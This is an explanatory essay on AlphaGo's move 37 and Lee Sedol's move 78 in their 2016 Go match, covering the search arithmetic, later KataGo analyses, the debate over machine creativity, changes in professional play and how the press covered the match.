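Move 37 makes more sense alongside AlphaGo's moves 13, 15 and 29, which Kierulf (2016) connects with it in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*. At move 13 AlphaGo left the lower right and played at the top, although professionals would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15 it made a small threat in the lower right that players normally save for much later. It added the extension along the bottom only at move 29. In Kierulf's view, the shoulder hit at P10 made this odd sequence work, because it supported the black stones below and also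 had some influence on the centre and the top.

Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply according to Dean, and more than 15 of the 95 minutes he had left according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. He played P11, directly above AlphaGo's stone, to protect his position further up the board. AlphaGo extended to O10, Lee played N12, and AlphaGo turned to the lower left. At move 63 AlphaGo took Q10, the point that should have secured the right side for White. By the closing phase, according to the same post, Lee had to defend part of that side from the second line.

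### What "one in ten thousand" measures

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". As Dean explains, the number comes from the policy network that DeepMind had trained to imitate strong players on an online server. If *s* is the position after Lee's move 36, the network's estimate was roughly

*p*(P10|*s*) = 0.0001.

This is an estimate of how often such players would choose P10 in that position, not of AlphaGo's chance of choosing it or of winning after it. It is also a poor measure of the move's quality, since the network gives a low probability both to blunders and to good moves that people overlook.

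With 36 stones on the board, 325 points were empty. A player who picked one at random would choose P10 with a probability of about 0.003, 30 times the network's estimate. The network had therefore learned from human games to avoid this kind of move.

The figure of 10,000 is a rough estimate. A position 36 moves into a game is almost always new, so nobody can look up how often people played P10 in it. The network had to generalise from similar positions, and its estimates for very rare moves are hard to check.

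Very unlikely moves are also more common as a group than the figure of 1 in 10,000 suggests. Suppose that 100 of the 325 empty points each had that probability. A human would then play one of them in 1 percent of such positions, or about once in a game if they made 100 moves. Google also gave a figure of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 two games later. Move 37 is remarkable because a program that could beat Lee chose it after searching ahead, not merely because a human was unlikely to play it.

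### How the search could choose it

The policy network's probability affects AlphaGo's search only through the bonus *u*, so AlphaGo can still choose a move that the network gave a probability of 0.0001. An example with invented values shows how.

Suppose that move A has a probability of 0.40 and an average result of 0.10, and that all *N* simulations so far have followed it. Move B, which stands for P10, has a probability of 0.0001. The search has not tried it yet, so its average counts as 0. By the rule given earlier, with the constant set to 5, A's bonus is about 2/√*N* and B's is 0.0005√*N*. As the search continues, A's bonus shrinks and B's grows. B gets its first simulation when

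0.0005√*N* > 0.10 + 2/√*N*,

which happens after about 48,000 simulations. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis said during the match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions per second, and the program took more than a minute over each move in game one. If each simulation means one evaluation, the search gets to B in about five seconds.

The next step depends partly on luck. Suppose the value network gives the position after B a value of 0.20, twice A's average. AlphaGo averages this with the result of a playout. The first simulation of B therefore counts as

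0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60

if the playout is a win, and as −0.40 if it is a loss. After a win, B's total is far above A's, and the search keeps following B. If its average then settles at 0.20, B has more visits than A after roughly another 48,000 simulations, and AlphaGo would play it. After a loss, the search would not return to B until it had run about 4 million simulations, which takes almost seven minutes. AlphaGo ran many simulations at once and spread them over different moves, so a single unlucky playout probably did less damage than this in practice.

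B only needs to be slightly better than A to overtake it in the end. Suppose a million simulations are split evenly between the two. A's bonus is then 0.004 and B's is practically zero, so B is ahead if its average result is more than 0.004 higher. That corresponds to a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of winning.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low probability. The example suggests that a small advantage would have been enough, provided that the search examined the move properly. But Bailey is probably right that the high estimate came from the value network, because the fast policy had learned only from human play. Bailey also concludes that the move was not inevitable. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo a second time, its self-play might never have explored positions of this kind.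 Even with the same networks, AlphaGo could have chosen differently, because its playouts are random.

### Reactions during and after the game

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating on DeepMind's English broadcast, put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off because he assumed someone had relayed the wrong move. His mistake is good evidence of how strange the move looked to an expert. He suggested that P7, which supports the black stones in the lower right, would have been more normal.

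Other professionals apparently thought the move was bad. In emeraldemon's thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* on a players' forum, one member had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move and rated it at the level of a 4- or 5-dan professional. The member thought this was the shoulder hit but was not sure. Another member replied that Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan known for building large centres, had pressed opponents from even higher, on the sixth line, and would probably approve. If Takemiya did play this way, move 37 was an unusual use of an idea that at least one top player had already tried.

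Fan Hui, by then an adviser to DeepMind, was also puzzled at first but came to admire the move during the game. Metz (2016) reports in the Wired article *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* that Fan said he had never seen a human play it and kept calling it beautiful.

After the game, Redmond praised AlphaGo's play as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues* quotes him as "very, very impressed" that AlphaGo had made adventurous and dangerous-looking moves work. According to Motherboard, Lee told reporters that AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game and that none of its moves had seemed unreasonable to him. He presumably included move 37 in that judgment, since he had just spent a large part of his remaining time on it.

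An Younggil was more measured in his commentary for Go Game Guru, where he called move 37 "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and Lee's answer "exquisite". He used "brilliant" only for moves 151, 157 and 159, which AlphaGo played near the end. An thought the lead had changed hands several times before the endgame, but Lee said he had never felt ahead.

Lee gave his best-known opinion of the move later, in the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017). He said he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, "but when I saw this move ...". He now considered the program creative. AlphaGo did in fact find the move by calculating probabilities, so Lee's remark is better read as a change of mind about what such calculation could produce.

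In September 2016 DeepMind published long commentaries on all five games. Fan wrote them with Gu Li, who had reportedly laughed during the second game, and Zhou Ruiyang, another 9-dan. They include AlphaGo's own assessments from the time of play, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). These assessments can't independently confirm that a move was good, because an error in the value network would affect both the choice of the move and its assessment.

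### What KataGo makes of the move

KataGo, which is much stronger than the Seoul version of AlphaGo and was trained without it, provides a more independent check. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, gave a fuller answer years later in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent. This is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure, but AlphaGo's policy network had learned to predict human moves, while KataGo's learned from self-play, so its probabilities show which moves a very strong program rates as promising.

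However, Wu adds that KataGo's evaluation of the position hardly changes during move 37 and the next two or three moves. Both players had other moves that were about equally good. Another participant in the discussion reports that KataGo rates move 37 as very good but not the best, and Lee's P11 as the best reply, which agrees with An's praise for Lee's answer. The reports differ slightly on whether KataGo would choose move 37 itself, possibly because of different versions or search times, but this matters little if several moves are almost equal.

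KataGo's evaluation of the position at move 37 in game two is probably reliable, because the position was smooth and had none of the large rings of stones that attacks on KataGo showed it can badly misjudge. According to Wu, programs are strongest in smooth positions, where many moves are plausible and no precise fight decides the result. They are relatively weak at sharp tactical calculation, he says, and professionals can still occasionally beat them there.

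### Did it decide the game?

The British Go Association's report calls move 37 "apparently" the turning point, but KataGo's evaluation shows almost no change there, when a turning point should have moved it in AlphaGo's favour. According to Hassabis's account in American Go E-Journal, AlphaGo's own estimate clearly favoured a win from about the midway point, whereas move 37 came less than a fifth of the way through the game. In An's view, the lead changed several times after the move, and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, which cites an expert commentary, also says that Lee was ahead for several stretches.

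The move could still have hurt Lee by using up his time or unsettling him. The same post calls it a blow "in human terms" and points out that Lee had to play the last quarter of the game in one-minute overtime periods, when he seemed to stumble for lack of time. Another 12 to 15 minutes might have helped him, but it is impossible to know how much, because he might have spent them on another difficult move long before the end.

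A psychological effect would also be little evidence of the move's quality. One participant in the LessWrong discussion cites Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, in which a move the computer reportedly chose at random unsettled Kasparov. A player can lose time and confidence over a bad move by an opponent who has just played very well. Lee had lost to AlphaGo the day before, so he had good reason to look for a deep purpose behind P10.

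### The dispute over creativity

Many discussions of creativity start from the definition of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Move 37 was certainly surprising. It was valuable in that it was a good move, although others were about as good. It was new at least in that position, but Takemiya's high presses make it less clear that the general idea was new.

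In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina accepts that AlphaGo's style of play is novel, surprising and valuable, and asks whether it also solves problems creatively by the standards of comparative psychology, which studies how humans and other animals think. Researchers in that field look at how an animal arrives at a solution. They give more credit to an animal that works through possible actions in its mind before it moves than to one that happens upon the answer by trial and error.

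Halina argues that AlphaGo has one important part of this ability. Its tree search builds scenarios by trying out moves and replies before the program plays. But AlphaGo has learned only about Go, so it lacks the generality of a person or an animal, which can use what it learned in one situation to solve a different kind of problem.

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, says in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that move 37 lay outside the traditional human way of playing and surprised even the people who had built the program. He calls it "an example of something being creative". But he also says that people can adapt to a change in a game's rules without another 2,000 years of practice, and that AI was still a long way from such flexibility.

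Computing power is a poor explanation of move 37. Wu explains that the lines of play that follow are not very complicated and contain no hidden tactic for a long search to find. The hard part is to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves, which no program can settle by checking every continuation. AlphaGo had to rely on what its value network had learned. Some observers still credited computing power for the win, including Banks (2016), who wrote in *Go wins for Google AI program* on the day of game two that "the brute force of computation" had won the contest.

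Wu calls the move "intuitive" for KataGo, whose network suggests it before any search. The word doesn't quite fit AlphaGo, whose policy network gave the move a very low probability. If AlphaGo had anything like intuition here, it was in its evaluation of the positions that followed, which it needed search to reach.

A deeper objection is that a program can pick a good move without understanding anything. One of DeepMind's own engineers says in the documentary that AlphaGo is "really a very, very simple program", and Dean largely agrees. The classic argument of this kind is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person answers messages in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book and never learns what they mean.

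Hsu (2020) regards the Chinese Room as a confusion. He suggests that things like understanding and intuition may be spread throughout a network and may always stay hidden there. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects to find understanding in a single component, but it does not establish that AlphaGo understood Go. Hsu also points out that AlphaGo overturned textbook theory and surprised Lee with an aggressive invasion, but this is evidence only of how well it played.

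Bailey sees no reason to deny that the move was creative, as long as people are willing to reduce creativity to sampling from probability distributions. Bailey also doubts that anyone should have been surprised, which would mean the surprise came mainly from what people believed about Go. Go has so many possible positions, Bailey argues, that it would have been stranger if millions of games of self-play had led only to moves that humans already knew.

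An amateur player in the LessWrong discussion objects to the debate over whether AlphaGo has intuition. The player argues that before 2016 people often said computers could not master Go because they had no intuition, and that once AlphaGo had won, people decided it must have intuition. Nobody had defined the word, so the win changed what people meant by it and did not test whether AlphaGo had it.

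This is a good objection to much of what people said in 2016, but it does not apply to Boden's definition, which is decades older than AlphaGo. By that definition, move 37 was creative, though only modestly valuable. However, the definition is undemanding because it considers only the result. Someone who thinks creativity also requires understanding, or the ability to carry ideas over to new problems, can accept every fact about the move and still deny that it was creative.

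### How human play changed

Whether or not the move was creative, it may have encouraged people to play differently. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), DeepMind's own account from a year after the match, describes players of all levels testing new moves and questioning inherited ideas. In it, Zhou Ruiyang says AlphaGo's play made professionals feel freer. Fan told the European Go Congress in July 2016 that the program was a perfect teacher (American Go E-Journal, 2016). But both Fan and Zhou worked with DeepMind, and impressions like these cannot show whether professionals' decisions improved.

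Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used the Go program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's preferred move. If KataGo gave its own choice a 52 percent chance and the human's 49 percent, for example, the human had given up three percentage points. A smaller loss meant a better decision. The analysis involved 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each decision.

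The researchers also measured novelty by going through the games in date order and looking for moves that nobody had played before at the same point in the same sequence. Every game of Go eventually includes such a move, so the interesting questions are how early it appears and whether the new moves are good.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They played new moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to give up traditional strategies and explore, and that this exploration improved their play.

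The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. The study compares professionals before and after a change that affected all of them at about the same time, so it has no similar group without access to AI. It also uses KataGo to measure the quality of moves, and many players now study with KataGo or similar programs. A player who learns to play more like KataGo will score better on this measure, even where the change makes little difference against another human. This probably does not account for all of the improvement, since KataGo is far stronger than any professional and the moves it rates highly are usually good.

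Move 37 is much harder to credit with the change. The study covers all kinds of moves and does not track shoulder hits on the fifth line. Players also saw many more of AlphaGo's games in the following years, including 60 straight online wins against professionals by a later version, Master. Wu writes that in many of those games, modern programs judge the human to have been far behind by the end of the opening, and he doubts this would happen as often today. He adds that later surprises from Go programs have had a much bigger impact on professional play than move 37. The amateur in the same discussion gives the example of a corner sequence in which one player invades directly beneath a stone on the fourth line. Several of its old continuations have practically disappeared.

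Wu guesses that players gain more from quick, consistent feedback on their own mistakes than from new openings. He thinks the small advantages new openings bring matter to top programs but are mostly lost among the larger errors in the rest of a human game. AlphaGo could not give players this feedback because DeepMind never released the program. KataGo could, and it also estimates the score in points, while earlier programs gave only a chance of winning. An interview in Lantz's *Go lives* describes the score estimates as the reason KataGo was immediately more useful for teaching. Players who had learned to count points could now see roughly how many they had lost through a mistake.

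Lee, who retired in 2019, spoke about AI and Go in a public conversation in September 2026, reported in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026). He said that a professional who understands even three of ten moves suggested by AI can be among the top players. He compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to the gap between heaven and earth, and attributed it to the enormous progress of AI. He also said that professionals, after many years of studying the programs, understand them much better and have started to play a human style of Go again.

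## Lee Sedol's move 78 and the name "divine move"

The Chinese professional Gu Li called Lee's move 78 in game four divine. The term "divine move" is older than the match, and players use it in two senses that are hard to reconcile. Professionals soon found a good answer to Lee's move, so whether it deserves the name depends on which sense is meant.

### The term

The Japanese phrase is *kami no itte* (神の一手), the Korean is *sinui han su* (신의 한 수) and the Chinese is *shen zhi yi shou* (神之一手). All three mean a single move by a god. The character 手 means both "hand" and "move", so some English speakers say "hand of God".

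Taken literally, a divine move is the perfect move that an all-knowing player would choose. The Japanese comic *Hikaru no Go*, which ran from 1999 to 2003, uses the idea in this sense. In it, the ghost of an ancient Go master returns to play again and seeks the Divine Hand, which TV Tropes explains as "the perfect decisive move".

Go players also use the phrase more loosely. *Question about the ear-reddening move (the divine move)* (2014), a forum post from two years before the Seoul match, quotes a definition then in circulation. A divine move had to be original and hard to see, and to combine strategy and tactics "to turn a losing game into a winning game". The post asks whether the most famous candidate, played by Honinbo Shusaku in 1846, qualifies. It is called the ear-reddening move because a doctor who was watching noticed that the opponent's ears had turned red.

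Strictly speaking, even a divine move cannot turn a lost game around. Komi rules out draws, so one side wins any given position if both play perfectly. White can win from a position that seems lost only if Black later makes a mistake or if people had misjudged the position.

According to *A Divine move in recent times?* (Shenzao, 2016), Gu Li called Lee's move 78 against AlphaGo a "divine move" while the fourth game was still going on. Popular accounts often describe AlphaGo's move 37 with the same awe.

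### Lee's plan

Lee played White. Early in the game he took territory in the corners and along the edges, and let AlphaGo build up strength at the top and in the centre. In this strategy, called *amashi*, White collects secure points first and then has to stop Black from turning the rest of the board into territory. Michael Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that Lee had been trying it since game two, "taking profit and then invading at the last minute", and that it had not worked before.

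David Ormerod of Go Game Guru thought that Lee wanted an all-or-nothing fight. AlphaGo was very good at gaining small advantages and then protecting its lead, but this skill would matter less if the whole game depended on whether one invasion lived or died. Ormerod inferred Lee's aim from the moves, but it fits the way Lee played.

Lee began his invasion of the top with move 40. AlphaGo gave up four stones elsewhere to keep the initiative, and by around move 70 it had a large framework in the centre with some weak white stones inside. Lee tried several forcing moves there between moves 72 and 76, and AlphaGo answered them well. Commentators were starting to think he had lost.

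Lee played move 78 at L11, next to the centre point, between black stones at K11 and M11. The move, called a wedge, threatened to separate the two black stones and help the white stones around them escape. AlphaGo answered with move 79 at K10, the centre point. According to Hassabis, its estimate of its chance of winning was then about 70 percent.

Lee continued at M10 and, after AlphaGo's reply, at K12. An Younggil and Ormerod called K12, move 82, another strong move. They had no objection to AlphaGo's moves 83 and 85. At about move 87 AlphaGo's estimate fell sharply, and from then until move 101 it played a series of plainly bad moves. It captured the stone at L11 with move 91, but Lee took the lead with his next move. An Younggil thought move 105 finally lost AlphaGo the game.

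AlphaGo played well again from moves 131 to 141, but it was too late to catch up. DeepMind had set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20 percent, so that it would give up roughly when a professional would. It resigned after Lee's move 180. Lee had been in overtime for part of this but, according to the British Go Association, still played very accurately.

### What DeepMind reported

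On the day of the game, DeepMind knew where AlphaGo had gone wrong but not why. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the mistake was at move 79 and that AlphaGo's evaluation didn't reflect it until around move 87. At the press conference he said that Lee's play had pressured the program into mistakes. *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* (Lee and Park, 2017), a Korea Times transcript, also quotes him as saying "we are not sure what happened yet". David Silver said that a program which learns for itself may have "holes in its knowledge", and that DeepMind needed very strong players to find them.

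One participant in a forum discussion suspected that Hassabis had shifted attention from AlphaGo's mistake to Lee's brilliance for good public relations. But Hassabis mentioned both in his own running report on the match.

Hassabis said in an interview a little later that AlphaGo had given Lee's wedge, move 78, a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. He mentioned the low probability again on BBC radio, where he called the move the turning point. The number presumably came from the policy network, like the one for move 37.

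### How a search can miss a reply

Ormerod noted straight after the game that DeepMind had not yet published an analysis, but he thought AlphaGo had run into a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. The search saves effort by neglecting moves that look irrelevant, so a line of play that begins with one can be "off the search radar" even if it decides the game.

AlphaGo's selection rule makes it possible to estimate how little attention the wedge got. If all of White's replies have the same average result, the search balances their bonuses, and the numbers of visits, *N*, end up roughly in proportion to the moves' probabilities:

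*N*(L11) ≈ 0.0001 × *N*(total).

At 10,000 positions per second, AlphaGo could run about 600,000 simulations in a minute of Lee's thinking time. The wedge would get 60 of them. A position joined the search tree only after about 40 visits, which would leave about 20 simulations to examine all of Black's answers and everything that followed. If Lee thought for ten minutes, the wedge would still get only 600 visits out of six million. These numbers assume that the wedge looked about as good as White's other moves, and it would get even fewer visits if it looked worse at first.

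But this explains only why AlphaGo was unprepared for the wedge. Once Lee had played the move, its probability no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could spend all its simulations on the reply. It took about a minute, as usual. One forum member suggested that the search achieved less than usual in that time, because AlphaGo reuses its earlier analysis of moves it expected, and it had analyzed the wedge very little. That may have contributed. Another member objected that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high for eight more moves, so a longer search at move 79 would probably have missed the problem too.

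The correct reply is also an obvious candidate, because it directly threatens to capture Lee's stone, so the policy network is very unlikely to have given it a probability as low as one in ten thousand. More likely, AlphaGo searched this reply but preferred K10 because it misjudged the positions that K10 led to. The error could have come from the value network, the playouts, or a later white move that the policy network again rated as very improbable. Distinguishing these causes would require AlphaGo's published statistics from that game, which the interviews do not discuss.

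The bad moves after 87 probably had a different cause. Ormerod called them typical of Monte Carlo programs, and the British Go Association describes them as strange moves that seemed to test Lee but lost points. Because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and not its score, it would gladly give up points when it was behind for a small chance of a swindle. Suppose that a sound move leaves it with a 30 percent chance. A crude threat wins at once if the opponent overlooks it, and otherwise costs a few points and leaves 25 percent. If the playouts overlook the threat one time in ten, the program will rate it at

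0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.325,

and prefer it to the sound move. Lee answered such threats every time, so each one only made AlphaGo's position worse. The search would normally find the answer to a simple threat, which limits this effect, but every exchange also pushes the bad news a few moves further away, where the search may no longer see it.

Fan, who could look at AlphaGo's data, writes that the program was "confused" in game four in a way it was not when it lost a group of stones in game five. In June 2016 Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, said at a Dutch university that the team had fixed the weakness. The new version kept Black's advantage after move 78.

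### Was the move sound?

Amateurs began to doubt the wedge within hours. On the day of the game, apetresc (2016) started the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* by asking what would have happened if AlphaGo had played L10, the point directly below Lee's stone, instead of K10. With black stones on three sides, the wedge would have been in *atari*, meaning that Black could capture it on the next move.

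As the thread went on, several professionals reached the same conclusion. Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan commentating for the American Go Association, could not find a way for White to succeed after L10, and neither could Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5-dan, in a video analysis. Cho Hyeyeon, another 9-dan, wrote that the wedge did not work even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position. An Younggil published what he considered Black's best line. In it, White replies at J11 and makes further threats on the left and in the centre. Black must finish with G10 to prevent a cut higher up at H14, or White escapes.

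An also admitted that he had not seen L10 while watching the game. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, checked the broadcasts by Gu Li and Ke Jie and found that neither had covered it. Gu may therefore not yet have looked at the best reply when he called the wedge divine. Other amateurs found L10 quickly, and one said that threatening the stone from above and then from below had been his first two ideas. Checking that the move works is much harder than seeing it. One member posted a line in which White escaped after L10, then withdrew it because he had overlooked a black move.

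L10 might not have ended the game either. In one analysis discussed in the thread, White gives up the escape and uses the threats to take about 10 points from Black at the top and gain about 15 on the right. White would be behind, but close enough to play on.

Later programs mostly confirm that Black was fine. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo still gives Black a comfortable lead after move 78. An early version of Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, gave Black a better than 80 percent chance of winning just before the wedge at L11. It never considered that move in about five million playouts. When an amateur played L11 for it, Leela Zero answered at K10, the same mistake AlphaGo had made.

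The amateur then let Leela Zero play both sides from there. It followed the real game through move 82 and chose a different black move at 83, and Black won. This suggests that K10 was a mistake but that AlphaGo lost the game through later moves. It was only one game, and both sides had the same blind spots, so White may have missed chances that Lee would have taken. But An's commentary supports the same conclusion, since he placed the losing move as late as 105.

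AlphaGo's 70 percent estimate may therefore have been about right when Lee played the wedge, but it stayed too high over the following moves as the position got worse.

### A good choice in a bad position

A move that fails against the best reply can still be the best move available. If White was already losing, every white move had a refutation, so having one doesn't make the wedge a mistake. White could still choose a move whose refutation was harder to find.

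Suppose that a quiet move gives White a 5 percent chance of winning, because a strong opponent rarely throws away a simple lead. A complicated move gives 2 percent if the opponent finds the right answer, which happens with probability *q*, and 60 percent if not. The complicated move is better when

0.02*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.05,

which is true for any *q* below about 0.95. White should choose it even against an opponent who answers correctly nine times out of ten.

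Go players distinguish this from a trick play, or *hamete*, in which a player chooses a worse move in the hope that the opponent will fall for it. Solomon called the wedge a brilliant hamete, then withdrew the description as disrespectful to Lee. A trick play leaves the player worse off if the opponent knows the answer. Lee gave up nothing by playing the wedge, because everyone in the discussion seemed to agree that it was his best move anyway.

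Lee's own explanation supports this. Asked about move 78 at the press conference, he said he had searched for another move and found none, and that the praise puzzled him. He had expected the fight in the centre to be easier and was afraid he would lose again. On this account, he found the wedge by ruling out everything else rather than by using knowledge of how AlphaGo's search worked.

The Korea Times (2016) reports that after his win, Lee thought AlphaGo was weaker with Black than with White. One win is little evidence for that, and AlphaGo beat him in game five when he used a similar plan as Black. A forum member thought AlphaGo might well have repeated its mistake if Lee had played the same moves again as White, but Lee had asked to play Black, so nobody found out.

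Lee became more dismissive of the move over time. In November 2019 he attributed his win to a bug in the program. An AFP report carried by Courthouse News quotes him as saying, "My white 78 was not a move that should be countered straightforwardly", and describes his play as "tricky". CNN (2019) reports him as saying that the move *could* not be countered straightforwardly. This makes the move sound much stronger and contradicts the professionals' analysis, since threatening to capture the stone is a very straightforward reply. In a 2020 television interview, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he said that he had won the game through luck.

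"Bug" is misleading if it suggests a programming error, because nothing DeepMind said points to faulty code. AlphaGo was working as designed but misjudged a difficult fight, so Silver's phrase about holes in its knowledge is a better description. Luck played a part, as Lee could not know that AlphaGo would choose K10. But a player losing to a stronger opponent needs luck, and Lee had found the move that gave him the best chance of it. He then had to play another 51 moves without letting AlphaGo back into the game.

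### Two moves, two standards

On the day of game four, Hassabis predicted in a tweet that people would discuss both Lee's move 78 and AlphaGo's move 37 "for a very long time" (quoted in International Business Times' *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo*, 2016). DeepMind gave both moves almost the same tiny probability.

AlphaGo's most admired move and its only loss both resulted from how its search handled unlikely moves. The search overcame the low probability of AlphaGo's own move in game two, but failed to deal with an unlikely move by Lee in game four.

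Many people took move 37 as a sign of insight in a machine but celebrated move 78 as human defiance. The Korea Times wrote that Lee's win was hailed as a "victory for humans", and according to beSUCCESS, reporters gave him a standing ovation when he came into the press conference. Hardly anyone had still expected him to win a game, which helps explain why the move seemed heroic.

| | Move 37 | Move 78 |
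|---|---|---|
| Player's situation | Even game, early on | Losing, in the middle of a fight |
| Probability given by AlphaGo's model of human play | About 1 in 10,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Verdict of later programs | One of several good moves | Black keeps the lead with the right answer |
| Effect on the result | Probably small | Decisive, because of AlphaGo's mistakes |

Move 37 is sounder than move 78, since KataGo's analysis shows no real fault in it, but move 78 did far more to change the game. Move 78 also comes much closer to the 2014 definition, which requires a move to turn a losing game into a winning one. Move 37 could not meet that condition because AlphaGo was not losing at the time.

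The low probabilities do not prove that either move was profound. One forum member called Lee's wedge an ordinary tactical move that AlphaGo should have seen. Another replied that it was unusual with a black stone already at M11, because it worked only in combination with a fight further out. A move that the online players in AlphaGo's training data would rarely try may also be less surprising from someone of Lee's strength. But Redmond, a 9-dan, said the move surprised him.

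### AlphaGo's honorary rank

Before the fifth game ended, the Korea Baduk Association (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go) announced that it had given AlphaGo a "divine" title of its own, an honorary 9-dan rank. The certificate had the serial number 001. A spokeswoman said that no person or machine had received an honorary professional rank before, according to *Google's AlphaGo gets 'divine' Go ranking* (2016), an AFP report. The citation praised AlphaGo's "sincere efforts" to master the Taoist foundations of Go and to reach a level "close to the territory of divinity".

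The press liked the last phrase. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ wrote that the rank was for players whose ability borders on "divinity", and ITPro went a little further with the headline *AlphaGo achieves near-divine status*. But the wording is traditional. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* explains that each dan rank has an old name in Korea, and that the name for 9 dan is *ip shin* (入神), a player who has "entered the realm of gods". Every 9-dan professional holds this title, including Lee, Gu and Redmond. The title had nothing to do with move 37 or any other single move, although two uses of "divine" within three days may have helped people confuse the two.

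## How the matches were staged, reported and retold

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's Seoul match in advance, but it held AlphaStar's first ten games in private and revealed them 36 days after the last one. Reporters in Seoul therefore had a week of suspense to cover, while those writing about AlphaStar got the results, the explanation and the only live game on the same day. This probably helps to explain why one move from Seoul became famous, and why so many people now retell its story slightly wrong.

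### A week in Seoul, one broadcast for AlphaStar

*The technological drama of AI* (Minocher, 2024) treats contests of this kind as media events, which communication research defines as broadcasts that interrupt daily life, with narrators, profiles of the participants and recaps of past highlights to prepare the audience. The AlphaGo match in Seoul fits this description well. Lee, a national champion, played at home for a $1 million prize, and two rest days gave commentators time to argue about what they had seen.

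Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes hundreds of journalists watching game one from two overflow rooms. Most depended on others to explain the board. Redmond told them that AlphaGo was playing more aggressively than it had against Fan Hui. After Lee resigned, the Korean commentator Kim Sung-ryong said that all the top professionals were in shock. David Silver, who had seen the program's statistics in Google's technical room, said that Lee had "pushed AlphaGo to its limits". Outsiders had no such statistics during the match, so the press had to rely on the company that built AlphaGo for the program's own estimates.

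The schedule also gave the story time to develop between games. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the broadcast of game three opened with a long interview in which a member of the AlphaGo team explained how the strange move of two days earlier had come about. The same post records that by 14 March an online rating list had put AlphaGo fourth in the world, pushing Lee down to fifth, a ranking that readers could follow without knowing anything about Go.

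AlphaStar's results had no such public build-up. Viewers of the January 2019 broadcast learned that it had won ten games weeks earlier, then watched MaNa beat it live. Journalists could lead with either the 10–0 score or the human comeback.

StarCraft II matches are also harder to retell. A newspaper can print a Go position and mark one stone. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute. At that speed, its 37th action would have come eight seconds into a game and would probably have been an order to a worker. AlphaStar's closest equivalent to a famous moment is the Stalker battle, which consisted of hundreds of small commands in three places.

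Announcing a match in advance also makes a loss hard to hide. Everyone would have known if AlphaGo had lost 5–0 in Seoul, but AlphaStar played TLO in private. If TLO had won 5–0, as Vinyals expected, DeepMind could have said nothing and trained for another month. There is no sign that it ever hid a lost match, but the public had to take its word for that. Retellings of a private match can also leave out details, and few accounts of the Fan Hui match mention the two fast games that Fan won.

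AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. It was stronger than it had been in Seoul, and it won all three games. The Chinese government banned live coverage, and Chinese fans complained about it online (Martin, 2017, *Chinese Fans Trash Blackout As Google AI Wins Again*). The Seoul match remained the standard story. The blackout may be one reason, but the match against Ke also had less suspense, because by then few people expected a human to win.

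### What studies of the coverage found

*Deep new* (Bory, 2019), the best-known study of the Seoul coverage, compares it with coverage of IBM's 1997 match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. It draws on newspapers, specialist magazines, biographies, live broadcasts and documentaries. According to Bory, IBM and the broadcasters presented the chess match as a fight between humanity and an obscure machine that relied on hardware and played like a human, while DeepMind and the media presented the Go match as a fruitful cooperation with a transparent program that relied on software and did not play like a human. Bory argues that companies use such stories to advertise what is new about their products, and that talk of beauty and trust can make people more willing to accept AI.

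Good evidence supports the first half of this contrast. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote in 1997 that Deep Blue had won its second game "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." But the quotation also shows that Deep Blue had been called creative almost twenty years before move 37. And not everyone in 2016 found AlphaGo inhuman. After game one, Kim compared it to a human professional "with the emotional element carved out".

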